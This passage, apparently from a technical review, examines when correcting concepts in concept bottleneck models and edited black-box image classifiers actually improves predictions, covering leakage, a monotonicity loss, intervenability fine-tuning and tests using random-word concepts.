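Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the true label is 1, but the encoder wrongly returns 0 for the concept. The encoder's value matches U, so Z is 0. The predictor infers that U is 0 and outputs 0 + 3 × 0 = 0, which is off by 1. An expert then corrects the concept to 1. Z is still 0, so the predictor infers that U matches the corrected value and is also 1. It outputs 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, which is off by 3.

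If the encoder errs with probability p, correction raises the expected squared error from p to b²p. This increase has no upper limit because b can be arbitrarily large. Localization holds exactly, and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding as p shrinks.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how real models will behave. With p = 0.1, the side channel lacks almost half of the information that sufficiency requires, so the conditions nearly hold only when the encoder rarely errs. The unlimited harm also depends on measuring squared error on a numerical label. In this construction, correction makes the errors larger but doesn't change which cases the model gets wrong.

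### Eighty sets of fifty concepts

Verghese and colleagues returned to the bird photographs to find out how often corrections make trained models' predictions worse. They drew sets of 50 concepts from the 312 that crowdworkers had marked, and used the workers' marks for each photograph instead of one list per species. For each set, they fitted a linear classifier to the 50 recorded values and measured how much uncertainty about the species was left. They chose 80 sets that ranged in incompleteness from 60% to 86% of the uncertainty left.

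The researchers trained three hybrid CBMs for each set, using image features from CLIP, a pretrained network they kept fixed. Each model had 50 concept scores, a side channel of 32 numbers and a linear predictor. The first model had ordinary training, the second added L_int, and the third added both L_int and a new term, the monotonicity loss. All three started from the same initial weights. With 50 concepts there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of corrections, so the researchers sampled 512 random orders and followed each from the first correction to the last.

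Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 with ordinary training but lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int, as intended. But L_int trains the model only on the full set of true values, and a model that does well with all 50 can still do badly with 10. In 91.2% of the sampled correction orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any corrections.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections give the predictor combinations of concept scores that never occurred in its training. If an expert sets "black wing" to 1 and hasn't yet corrected "white wing", which the encoder put at 0.9, the predictor has to classify a bird whose wings are both solid black and solid white. This can happen even if the concept list is complete. If the list is incomplete, the predictor also relies on links between the scores and the side channel, and corrections break those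 too. Consistent with this, models with less complete concept lists showed more partial harm and more full harm.

The monotonicity loss penalizes harmful steps directly:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)].

Here ℓ_S is the loss on one photograph after the corrections in S, and ℓ_{S∪{i}} is the loss after one more. The penalty equals the increase in loss from the extra correction, or zero if the loss falls or stays the same. Each training batch of photographs uses five sampled steps of this kind, with S containing anywhere from no corrections to all but one. The penalty adjusts the predictor and the side channel but not the concept scores, because the model could otherwise reduce it by distorting its concept predictions.

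With this term added, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2% to 51.4%. The worst harm found in each model, averaged over the 80 sets, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9% with ordinary training, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both terms.

The percentages make the harm look larger than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point. With L_int, the average worst-case rise is 0.0054, which is like lowering the probability of the correct species from 60% to 59.7%.

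The benefits were just as small. Lowering the loss by 0.0019 is like raising that probability from 60% to 60.1%, and it took an expert 50 answers per photograph. When corrections make so little difference overall, small fluctuations are enough to push the loss above its starting point at some point in most orders. Corrections produced large gains in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment, but the labels there were species-level. The individual labels are noisier, so some of the harm may come from "corrections" that were wrong. The models also differ in other ways, such as the size of the side channel, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

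A lack of harm also does not show that a model uses its concepts. A predictor that ignored the concept scores and relied only on the side channel would have a monotonicity loss of zero. Training could therefore reduce harm partly by making the predictor less sensitive to concepts. False-value interventions would help test whether this happens.

Verghese and colleagues also trained 10,500 small models on artificial data with five known concepts, few enough to check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. Without either extra loss term, 84% of the orders were harmful. L_int mainly reduced the harm from full correction, and the monotonicity loss mainly reduced the worst harm from partial correction, so neither could replace the other.

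### What a smooth curve can hide

Most published intervention curves average over the order of corrections as well as over photographs. Suppose a model has two concepts and is right 70% of the time with neither corrected and 80% with both. Correcting only the first concept lowers accuracy to 66%, while correcting only the second raises it to 84%. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy rises evenly from 70% to 75% to 80%, although half of all users would make the model worse with their first correction.

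The smooth curves that *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* presents as a sign of minimal leakage are averages of this kind, over five random orders of concept groups. The paper also summarizes a curve by its average gain per step,

(1/n) Σ (A_i − A_{i−1}) = (A_n − A_0)/n,

where A_i is the accuracy after i of n corrections. Everything between the two ends cancels out. A model that goes from 60% to 50% to 80% gets the same score as one that goes from 60% to 70% to 80%. The paper treats negative values as a sign of possible leakage, but harm from partial corrections need not produce one.

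The paper's separate leakage measurements don't match its interpretation of the curves either. One of them, the oracle impurity score, measures how much more a model's concept representations reveal about other concepts than the true labels would. On the bird data, an ordinary joint CBM scored 4.7, and the paper attributes the dips in that model's curve to leakage. IntCEM, the embedding model trained for corrections, still scored about 6.1 after the paper's own treatment for leakage, yet the paper describes its curve as rising smoothly.

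### Intervention curves as evidence of leakage

Leakage does not always make corrections harmful. A hybrid CBM trained with L_int still receives plenty of extra information, but its predictions improve when concepts are corrected. Almudévar and colleagues measured heavy leakage on MPI3D, but they report that corrections changed performance very little there because the listed concepts were poor predictors of the label.

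Correcting a concept can make the prediction worse even without leakage. In the bird experiments of Shin and colleagues, entering 0 for hidden body parts was enough to cause this. Wrong labels, badly chosen percentiles and impossible combinations of concepts can also do it. A fall in accuracy is therefore a reason to look for leakage, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

A curve is more informative when compared with a reference predictor trained only on the true concepts, like the one Margeloiu and colleagues used. If a strict CBM beats this reference before any corrections, its scores must contain information that the true values lack. If a model beats the reference after every concept has been corrected, as the residual model of Marcou and colleagues did on 22 bird concepts, the extra information must be reaching the predictor by a path that the corrections don't overwrite. Both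 conclusions require a reference that makes the best possible use of the true values, since otherwise the model may just have a better predictor.

Even then, the comparison can't show whether the extra information is unrelated to the concept. The usual definition counts anything beyond the recorded label as leakage. If the dataset records a bone spur only as 1 or 2, and the encoder returns 1.4 for a medium-sized spur, the extra detail counts as leakage although it describes the spur. Direct measures that compare scores with recorded labels have the same limitation. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) avoids it by generating artificial data. The researchers control how much information the true concepts contain and how much of the rest can leak, so they know the source of everything that helps to predict the label.

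## Intervening on an ordinary neural network

Every model corrected in the experiments so far had learned named concepts during training. An ordinary image classifier has not, and Koh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that methods for finding concepts in a finished network do not allow straightforward interventions. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues found a way to intervene on such networks in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). If an expert can correct a standard network too, a CBM has an advantage in this respect only if corrections improve its predictions more.

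### Editing a hidden layer

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and an experimenter can split it at any layer. Let h be the part before the split, which maps the image x to an activation z = h(x), a list of unlabeled numbers. Let r be the rest of the network, so the prediction is ŷ = r(z).

Laguna and colleagues first train a probe q, a small classifier that estimates the concepts from z. This requires some images with concept labels but doesn't change the network. When an expert supplies concept values c′ for an image, the program searches for an activation z′, close to z, for which the probe outputs those values. It then passes z′ through the rest of the network to get the new prediction, r(z′).

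Ideally, z′ would be the nearest activation for which q(z′) = c′. In practice, the program looks for the z′ that minimizes

λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′),

where L_C is the concept error and d is the distance between the two activations. This λ has nothing to do with the one in joint training. It sets how far the edit may move the activation to satisfy the probe. For concepts the expert hasn't corrected, c′ contains the probe's own estimates, so the search also tries to leave those unchanged.

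Suppose the layer has only two numbers, and the half-hidden cardinal produces z = (0.5, 0). The probe computes the crest logit as 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 2, which gives −0.5, or a probability of 0.38. The smallest change to z that raises the logit to 2, or a probability of 0.88, gives z′ = (0.8, 0.4).

The edit's effect on the prediction depends on the rest of the network. If the network's score for "cardinal" is 4z₁ + 2z₂ − 3, the edit raises it from −1 to 1 and the prediction flips. If the score is instead 4z₁ − 3z₂ − 1, the edit leaves it at 1. Then the probe can still read the crest from the layer, but the network's prediction doesn't use it.

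### Intervenability as a measure and a training objective

Laguna and colleagues define a model's intervenability as the expected reduction in its loss from an intervention:

E[L_Y(r(z), y) − L_Y(r(z′), y)].

The formula averages over images and over the corrections that the intervention policy makes. For a CBM, the list of concept values replaces z, and the corrected list replaces z′. The formula is intervention harm with the sign reversed, averaged over possible corrections.

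A network can be trained to increase this quantity, but maximizing it alone would be a mistake. The difference also grows if the uncorrected predictions get worse. Laguna and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary loss. Subtracting β times the intervenability from that loss gives

(1 − β) L_Y(r(z), y) + β L_Y(r(z′), y),

with β above 0 and at most 1. In their experiments β is 1, so only the loss after the edit remains. They update r and keep h and the probe fixed, because any change to h would change the activations that the probe has learned to read. During this fine-tuning, a random half of the concepts receive their true values each time. An average improvement at other numbers of corrections could still hide some harmful ones, as Verghese and colleagues found in hybrid CBMs that had trained only with full corrections.

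Correcting concepts in a network that hasn't been fine-tuned tests whether ordinary training taught the network to use them. After fine-tuning, the same intervention tests how well a network can learn to respond to corrections. Concept embedding models learn this in a similar way, from simulated corrections.

### Results on seven datasets

The synthetic data have 50,000 examples, each with 1,500 input features and 30 concepts. Randomly generated neural networks produce the concepts from the inputs and the label from the concepts. In an incomplete version, the label also depends on 90 further concepts that no model receives.

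Laguna and colleagues used AwA2 for animals and CUB for birds, with one list of concepts per species. For CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, the concepts came from the language model GPT-3, and the concept labels came from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The chest x-rays came from one hospital in Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and one at Stanford (CheXpert). In both x-ray datasets, the label is whether the radiologist's report contains any finding, and the 13 concepts include pneumonia, fracture and edema.

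The table gives the AUC on the label before any corrections. Laguna and colleagues presented the post-correction results as curves, so the last column describes in words how the models compared.

| Data | Black box | Fine-tuned black box | CBM | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.713 | Fine-tuned model level with the CBM, untuned one well behind |
| Synthetic, incomplete | – | – | – | Both black boxes ahead of the CBM |
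| Animals (AwA2) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 | Fine-tuned model ahead of the CBM |
| Birds (CUB) | – | – | – | CBM does very well; fine-tuning helps the black box considerably |
| Small images (CIFAR-10) | 0.879 | 0.873 | – | Fine-tuned model ahead of the other methods, no CBM tested |
| Chest x-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.765 | Fine-tuned model ahead of the CBM, untuned one doesn't improve |

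The results on ImageNet and the Stanford x-rays were much the same as those on CIFAR-10 and the Boston x-rays. On the synthetic data, the differences before corrections were no larger than the variation between runs.

The CBM most clearly outperformed the untuned network on the complete synthetic data, where the label depends on the inputs only through the listed concepts, as a CBM assumes. Fine-tuning the network removed that advantage. When 90 relevant concepts were missing, the CBM did worse than even the untuned network, which could use other information in the inputs.

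On the animals, every method was close to perfect, so the fine-tuned network's lead matters little in practice. On the birds, fine-tuning made the network noticeably less accurate before corrections. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to a weak association between the bird concepts and what the black box had learned.

On the x-rays, the network gained nothing from true concept values before fine-tuning, perhaps because its predictions may not have relied much on those concepts. After fine-tuning, it was more accurate than the CBM both with and without corrections.

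The CBM in these comparisons was always trained jointly. Laguna and colleagues found that independent and sequential training gave comparable curves on the synthetic data and the Boston x-rays. They report no such check for the animals or birds, and other researchers have found that independent training makes a large difference on the birds after corrections. Laguna and colleagues also didn't test a concept embedding model. So the fine-tuned network beat a standard CBM, but not necessarily the best concept-based model available.

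### What the other baselines show

Laguna and colleagues also used the same concept labels in several other methods. One of them, multitask fine-tuning, trained the black box to predict the concepts alongside the label. On the complete synthetic data, this raised the AUC of its concept predictions from 0.716 to 0.784, while fine-tuning for intervenability left it at 0.716. But the multitask version responded less to corrections, and on the incomplete data it gained less from them than the untuned network did, so training a network to predict the concepts better doesn't make it use them.

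Another baseline, the post hoc CBM, places a concept layer on top of a trained network's features and then trains a new predictor on the concept estimates. It worked almost as well as the fine-tuned network on the complete synthetic data. On the incomplete data, corrections made it worse, and on the x-rays they helped slightly, had no effect or did harm. Adding a side channel from the original features raised its accuracy a little but did not make corrections more effective. Laguna and colleagues suspect that leakage is the cause.

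Another method appended the concept values to the hidden activation as extra inputs, with 0.5 standing for "unknown". This also did worse than the untuned network on the incomplete data, which is surprising because the model receives the expert's answers directly and doesn't need a probe. This may be because the lower part of the network was fixed during training and had already learned to predict the label without concepts.

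### Fewer concept labels

Training a CBM requires concept labels for the whole training set, while the probe and the fine-tuning require them only for a validation set. For the Boston x-rays, that means labeling about 5,400 images instead of about 43,400. On the complete synthetic data, Laguna and colleagues normally used 10,000 validation examples, but corrections still had a substantial effect with only 50.

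CBMs trained on the same small sets did much worse. That comparison is a little unfair, because the CBM had to learn the whole task from 50 examples, while the black box had already learned it from 30,000 examples with ordinary labels. The post hoc CBM is a better comparison because it started from the same trained network, and its response to corrections also dropped considerably with few labels.

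The method also suits networks that are too large to retrain. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion as the lower part of the classifier. Retraining it as a CBM was infeasible, but fine-tuning took at most an hour.

### Giving every model the same answers

Most experiments compare a corrected CBM with a black box that received no help. This mixes the value of the architecture with the value of what the expert knows. Let A_CBM(n) be the CBM's accuracy after n corrections, and let A_BB(n) be the accuracy of a black box that gets the same n answers. The gain over an uncorrected black box, which Skirzyński and colleagues also measure, then has two parts:

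A_CBM(n) − A_BB(0) = [A_CBM(n) − A_BB(n)] + [A_BB(n) − A_BB(0)].

The first bracket measures the CBM's advantage over an ordinary network when both receive the expert's answers, and the second measures how much those answers improve the ordinary network. In the example where the CBM rises from 80% to 88% while the black box stays at 86%, the CBM leads by 2 percentage points. If an edited black box reaches 90% with the same answers, those 2 points consist of −2 from the architecture and +4 from the expert's information, so the CBM beats the baseline only because the baseline didn't receive the answers.

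The comparison by Laguna and colleagues avoids this problem because the edited black boxes and the CBM get the same concept values at test time. Their training still differs, since the black boxes use fewer concept labels and the fine-tuned one is trained with corrections.

A designer could also build a rival that accepts the expert's answers by training a network from the start with both the image and the concept values as inputs. Training would hide a random selection of the values so that the network learns to work with any number of them. The appended version above is a limited form of this, because only its upper layers learn to use the concepts. A network trained from the start in this way couldn't display its own concept estimates, but a user who only wants to enter corrections wouldn't need them.

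A simpler baseline is a predictor that receives only the true concepts, not the image. In their 2025 paper on leakage poisoning, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used this baseline to define a requirement called bounded intervenability. A model with any set of corrected concepts must be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor given only those concepts. They approximated that predictor with a small neural network. On noisy images, most models that let extra information reach the label fell below this minimum, although MixCEM usually stayed near or above it. When a model falls below it, predicting the label from the expert's corrections alone would be more accurate than using the model.

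Once this competing model has the full species-level concept lists, no other model can beat it on the animal and bird datasets. A high score on those datasets after full correction is therefore little evidence about any model that also receives the image.

Finally, the expert could give the label directly instead of correcting the concepts. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist may override the model, but reply that the relationship between the concepts and the label is often nonlinear and unknown to the user. That is a good answer when the user can see that a bird has a crest but doesn't know the species.

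In Laguna and colleagues' x-ray task, the network predicts whether an x-ray has a finding, but a radiologist who enters "pneumonia present" has already established that it does. A rule that answers "finding" whenever any listed disease is present would probably be right most of the time, without a neural network. Laguna and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so their curves show that fine-tuning helps a network use the radiologist's answers, but don't show whether the radiologist needs the network.

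### Whether the edit represents the concept

Someone who prefers CBMs could object that comparing them with an edited black box is unfair, because the edit may not make the change the expert intended. In the two-number example, the edit changes the probe's reading to "crest present", but there may be no crested bird that produces the activation (0.8, 0.4). If most crested birds in the probe's training set were red, moving in the probe's "crest" direction could also make the activation more like a red bird's. The search is meant to preserve the readings of other listed concepts, but it doesn't protect properties that have no probe.

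Species-level labels make this worse. A probe for "stripes" can succeed by detecting the striped species, and an edit that satisfies all 85 animal concepts may simply move the activation to where activations for the right species usually lie. Accuracy would then rise because the edit conveyed the species rather than its stripes.

Some of Laguna and colleagues' results support this worry. On the synthetic data, edited activations mostly stayed close to the originals with λ = 0.2, but many lay outside the original range with λ = 0.4. The main experiments used λ = 0.8. Higher values made corrections more effective, but also moved the activations further from any the network had computed from real inputs.

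Whether an ordinary network counts as "intervenable" can also depend on the choice of distance between activations. When the researchers measured the angle between activations instead of the straight line between them, corrections slightly lowered the untuned network's AUC on the animals. The fine-tuned network did equally well with both distances.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested similar edits more directly in the language model BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited BERT's activations to try to change its representation of whether the subject is singular or plural, then checked the edit with separately trained probes. The edit should be complete, meaning it fully changes the represented number of "boy", and selective, meaning it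 leaves that of "keys" alone.

A study of BERT compared six intervention methods, including three that follow the gradient of a probe's error, as Laguna and colleagues' method does. All six showed a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that give a property a new value were much more reliable than methods that delete it, which is somewhat reassuring for concept corrections, since they also set new values. These results may not carry over to image classifiers, but the same check with separate probes would work there.

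Laguna and colleagues found that corrections were more effective with nonlinear probes than with linear ones. But according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), more powerful edits can also do more unintended damage to other properties, which makes it hard to tell which change altered the model's behavior.

Fine-tuning makes edits more useful but less informative about the original network. The upper layers train on edited activations, so they can learn to respond to an edit as intended even if no real image would produce those activations. This may not matter to a doctor who wants a better prediction, but a researcher who wants to know whether the original network used the concept has to look at the results from before fine-tuning.

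The objection about faithfulness also applies to CBMs, where a score called "curved beak" may track the species and a correction can erase leaked information. It is a reason to check both kinds of model, but a comparison of how accurately they use an expert's answers should still include the black box.

### Later work on correcting black boxes

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Intervening in Black Box* that edits of this kind work on one image at a time, leave the network's parameters unchanged and need extra data for the probe. Their method builds a small CBM that imitates the black box on classes it often confuses, removes the concepts that contribute most to the mistakes, and trains the black box to match the result. Accuracy rose by at most 2.64%. No expert supplies anything at test time, so the original network is a fair baseline. But the method serves a different need from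 edits to single images, because a permanent change to the network doesn't let a doctor correct the prediction for one difficult x-ray.

Espinosa Zarlenga came closest to confirming this in 2026, when he made an ordinary network correctable without a probe. He assigned each of 22 neurons in the last hidden layer to a bird concept, then trained the network with the same L_int term as his hybrid CBM, using these neurons in place of the concept scores. The training did not penalize wrong concept estimates, and hundreds of other neurons also fed into the prediction. After this training, correcting the 22 neurons made the network more accurate.

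Without correction, the neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the hybrid CBM. The same trends appeared on other data, including AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts and a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images per class.

This supports the claim that corrections can work without a bottleneck, but it loses the saving in labels, because training needs concept values for every image. Like the appended-concept baseline of Laguna and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga's network receives the expert's answers as numbers next to an ordinary hidden activation, but all of its layers were trained with those answers present. Its success suggests that the baseline did badly because of how it was trained, and that a black box with concepts as inputs could compete with CBMs better than the 2024 results imply.

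## Models compared without interventions

Human concept labels are slow and expensive to collect. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used a language model to list the concepts and a vision-language model, trained to match images with text, to score each image on them. This lets them build a CBM for almost any collection of photographs. But most of these concepts have no recorded true values, so the standard intervention test has no oracle.

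### Names and scores from other models

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) describes three such designs from 2023, none of which relies on people to label whether an image shows a concept, such as a bird's crest. The label-free CBM asks a language model for visual features of each class. It then trains a layer on top of an image network so that each output follows the similarity between the image and one phrase, as measured by the vision-language model CLIP. LaBo selects a subset of the phrases and uses CLIP's similarity scores directly. LM4CV learns a small number of useful directions in CLIP's text space and names each one after the nearest phrase.

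Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's similarity scores with an object detector that accepts text queries. The detector searches each training photograph for the phrases that the language model listed for that photograph's class. A phrase is labeled present if the detector finds it with enough confidence, and absent otherwise. Phrases it never finds are removed, including some that no image could show, such as "loud music". The concept layer trains on the remaining labels.

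Some newer methods find patterns first and name them afterwards. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained black-box classifier. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned patterns. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for a pattern based on ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't. It then labels the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new concept layer learns from those labels.

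*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a sparse autoencoder, but keeps only the patterns needed to match a black-box teacher. Its five research questions cover accuracy, the number and consistency of the concepts, the selection method and the transfer to text, but not whether correcting a concept improves a prediction.

Almost half of the field now gets its concepts from other models. The survey by Knab and colleagues has a table of 108 works that records where each one gets its concept names. Counting the entries by year gives this:

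| Year | Works in the table | Names at least partly from language or vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 10 | 0 |
| 2023 | 11 | 5 |
| 2024 | 33 | 13 |
| 2025 | 49 | 29 |
| Early 2026 | 5 | 3 |

In 37 of these 50 works, such models supply all the names and scores. The table records where concepts come from but not how researchers tested them, so it can't show how many of these papers left out interventions. Knab and colleagues do report that the field has no standard way to evaluate them.

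### Why the oracle is missing

The bird dataset's human labels cover only its own 312 attributes. Crowdworkers never labeled the phrases that a language model writes, such as "small delicate body". Some machine-written phrases are impossible to check from an image. De Santis and colleagues, for example, found "warm to the touch" in a list written for photographs of skin lesions.

One solution is to use another model as the expert, as Laguna and colleagues and Vandenhirtz and colleagues did on everyday images. But such a model makes many mistakes. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels for 293 bird attributes. They agreed in 69% of cases when GPT-4.1 was given 25 photographs at a time, and in 74% when it was given one at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the crowdworkers' labels. In a similar check by Srivastava and colleagues, their detector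 found 97% of the features in the human labels, but about 28% of its detections were not in those labels.

Corrections are also not independent of the training labels if the same labeler provides both. A correction then only moves a score towards the labels the concept layer learned from, and any mistake the labeler makes consistently will look correct.

Researchers can run the usual intervention test even on a model built from a trained black box, as long as human concept labels exist. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) split a trained network into several small rule-based models and a remainder that they leave unexplained. They report that when they corrected concepts at test time, their method clearly outperformed models designed around concepts from the start. Their data include the bird images and the animal images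 of AwA2, both of which have such labels.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models have to tell male cardinals from waxwings. Both birds have crests, but only the cardinal is red all over. Each model has a single concept and answers "cardinal" if the concept's score is above 0.5. Model A's concept is "red plumage", and its score follows the colour of the feathers. Model B's concept is "crest", but its score follows the species, high for cardinals and low for waxwings. On 50 photographs of each bird, both models get 45 right per species.

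Model B could easily arise by accident. A language model might list "crest" for the cardinal but omit it for the waxwing. If a detector then searches for crests only in the cardinal photographs, every waxwing in the training data will be labeled as having no crest.

| | Model A, "red plumage" | Model B, "crest" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without corrections | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy after a birdwatcher enters the true values | 100% | 50% |
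| Accuracy after corrections from the machine-made labels | 100% | 100% |

The birdwatcher sees a crest in all 100 photographs and enters a 1 each time, so model B calls every bird a cardinal. Task accuracy can't distinguish the two models. Concept accuracy can't either if the evaluator measures it against the machine-made labels, because both models then score 90%. An intervention test also wouldn't reveal the difference if those labels served as the oracle.

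Real models differ less neatly, but Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that x-ray models with similar accuracy can respond differently to corrections of their predicted concepts. Ranking models by accuracy therefore doesn't show which of them use the concepts on their lists to make predictions.

### Random words as concepts

If high accuracy came from meaningful concepts, meaningless ones should do much worse. Srivastava and colleagues prove that this need not happen when the encoder's last step and the predictor are both linear. Let d be the number of features in the image network's summary of a photograph, and let each of k "concept" scores be a random weighted sum of those features. Take any linear classifier with weights w that works directly on the features. The best linear classifier on the random scores can imitate its output with an expected squared error of at most

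λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d.

Here λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. The concept layer in this proof is untrained. With 512 features, 256 random scores halve the limit, and 512 reduce it to zero.

The proof suggests a remedy, which is to restrict how many scores the predictor can use. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts as the average number of non-zero weights per class, and compare models at a value of 5. These are their results on the birds, with two different image networks:

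| Model, five concepts per class on average | CLIP network | Network trained on the birds |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | – |
| LM4CV | 3.6% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With the CLIP network, the restriction works as intended in the comparison with VLG-CBM, which beats the random scores by 35 points. With the network trained on the birds, the random scores beat the label-free CBM by 15 points and come within 7 of VLG-CBM. That network had already learned to tell the species apart, so even a random mixture of its features probably contains a lot of information about the species. When the researchers averaged accuracy over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, VLG-CBM's lead over the random scores fell to 2.4 points. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a small limit to control leakage, but how well this works evidently depends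 on the image network.

De Santis and colleagues then replaced VLG-CBM's own phrases with random ones such as "bird pizza" and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The model came close to the black box's accuracy of 76.7% while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The cause is the same as in model B. The procedure assigns each phrase to particular species and searches for it only in photographs of those species, so learning to detect "bird pizza" is nearly the same as learning to detect the species. Limiting the number of concepts doesn't prevent this, because one phrase's score is enough to predict the species.

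When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search for every phrase in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random phrases, and the real ones did only slightly better. Their own model did better on this test when it used few concepts. With three to five concepts, real names gave higher accuracy than random ones, but from about ten upwards, random names did about as well. They count the concepts used as the average number needed to make up 95% of the total contribution to a class's score, where a concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight.

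After finding that linear models work just as well with random strings, Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the encoder so that the two matrices no longer combine into one. On photographs in 100 categories, using irrelevant words then lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 60%. The words now matter, but accuracy is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, even when the vocabulary has no connection to the images.

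Tapli and colleagues want comparisons between relevant and irrelevant concept lists to become standard. The comparison takes little effort and needs no oracle. If random words do as well as relevant concepts, the model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts matter. Doing better than random words is weaker evidence that they do matter, because some of the concept scores, like "crest" in model B, can still act as codes for a class.

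### Tests that need no true values

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether a short explanation accounts for a model's answer. They kept the five largest weights for each class and set the others to zero. This changed 49% of predictions for the label-free CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, but only 0.1% for VLG-CBM. For the first three, a display of the top five concepts would often leave out concepts that decided the answer. The comparison somewhat favors VLG-CBM, because only VLG-CBM had been trained under a limit of five. Models A and B would both pass with no changed predictions, since each has only one concept to display.

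Online workers also rated which of two explanations was more reasonable, on a scale where 3 is a tie and 5 strongly favours VLG-CBM. The average was 3.33 against the label-free CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV, a slight preference for VLG-CBM. But workers could find "crest" a reasonable explanation for a photograph of a cardinal even if the model's score for "crest" has nothing to do with crests.

Switching off a concept comes closer to an intervention. De Santis and colleagues show a skin lesion that their model misclassified as a basal cell carcinoma, partly because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. However, this is a single example, picked from the model's mistakes. A full test would also count how many correct diagnoses such edits make wrong.

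A user can edit a post hoc CBM, which is built on top of a finished network, by changing a weight. This affects every later prediction, whereas correcting a score affects only one image. For example, if a model treats snow as evidence that a dog is a husky, the user can set the weight from "snow" to "husky" to zero, then measure accuracy on huskies photographed indoors. This doesn't require knowing the true concept values. An improvement is a real benefit and shows that the "snow" score carried misleading information, but not that the information was about snow. If the score had actually followed bright backgrounds of any kind, deleting its weight might have helped just as much.

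Ghosh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto new backgrounds. They used the rules extracted from the black box to find that it relied on a shortcut, then removed the shortcut with a normalization technique. The concepts served to diagnose the problem, and the measure of success was whether the repaired model did better.

None of these tests checks whether a score tracks the property it is named after, but editing the image can. For naming learned patterns, Stammer and colleagues recommend methods that generate or alter images to find out, for instance, whether a pattern responds to colour or to shape. If someone painted over the cardinal's crest, a score that tracked the crest would fall, while model B's would stay high. Editing the image tests only the encoder, though, not how the predictor uses a corrected value.

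### A hint chosen from the right answer

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) does report an intervention, on a model that has no list of concept scores. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, a program removes any class names from them, and a text classifier predicts the class from the remaining words. The classifier never receives the image, so its only information about the bird comes from the captions.

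The researchers find the concepts by erasing phrases from the captions of training images that the classifier got right. They record how much each erasure lowers the score for the true class, then group similar phrases and rank the groups by the total drop.

Cagliyan and colleagues intervened on test images from the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset, adding the top-ranked phrase for the image's true class to every caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on small everyday images, and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. They present these gains as evidence of faithfulness.

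However, the program has to look up the right answer before it can choose the phrase. It then picks the phrase that most raised the score for that answer in training, so accuracy should improve whatever the phrase means. If "bird pizza" had appeared only in captions of cardinals, erasing it would have lowered the cardinal score, which would have put it at the top of the cardinal list. Adding it to the captions of misclassified cardinals would then have raised accuracy.

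The phrase doesn't have to be true of the photograph either. If the top phrase for cardinals were "bright red feathers", the program would add it to the captions of brown females too, and because it leaves the old description in place, the caption would call the same bird both brown and red. The added phrase also always comes from the correct species, whereas in an ordinary intervention someone might ask whether the bird has a crest and get an answer that favours the wrong species. The species-level labels in the usual bird experiments have part of this flaw, but there the oracle supplies the values of all the concepts, not just the most persuasive one.

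The gain shows that the classifier responds to a change in its text, but it still misclassified 44.5% of the bird images with a strong hint in every caption. The published results cover only phrases from the true class. A useful control would be to add the top phrase of a wrong class. If that shifted predictions towards the wrong class just as strongly, the original gain would mostly measure how easily a phrase changes the classifier's predictions.

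A better test would be to have someone who doesn't know the species compare the caption with the photograph and rewrite anything false. Captions suit this test because anyone who can read can correct them.

Cagliyan and colleagues also replaced the original phrases in VLG-CBM with their own. With five concepts per class, accuracy on the birds rose from 75.8% to 76.3%, and they conclude that their phrases capture evidence relevant to the decision. But random phrases had brought VLG-CBM close to the accuracy of a black box, so a half-point gain in this model is weak evidence for that conclusion.

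### Which claims need the test

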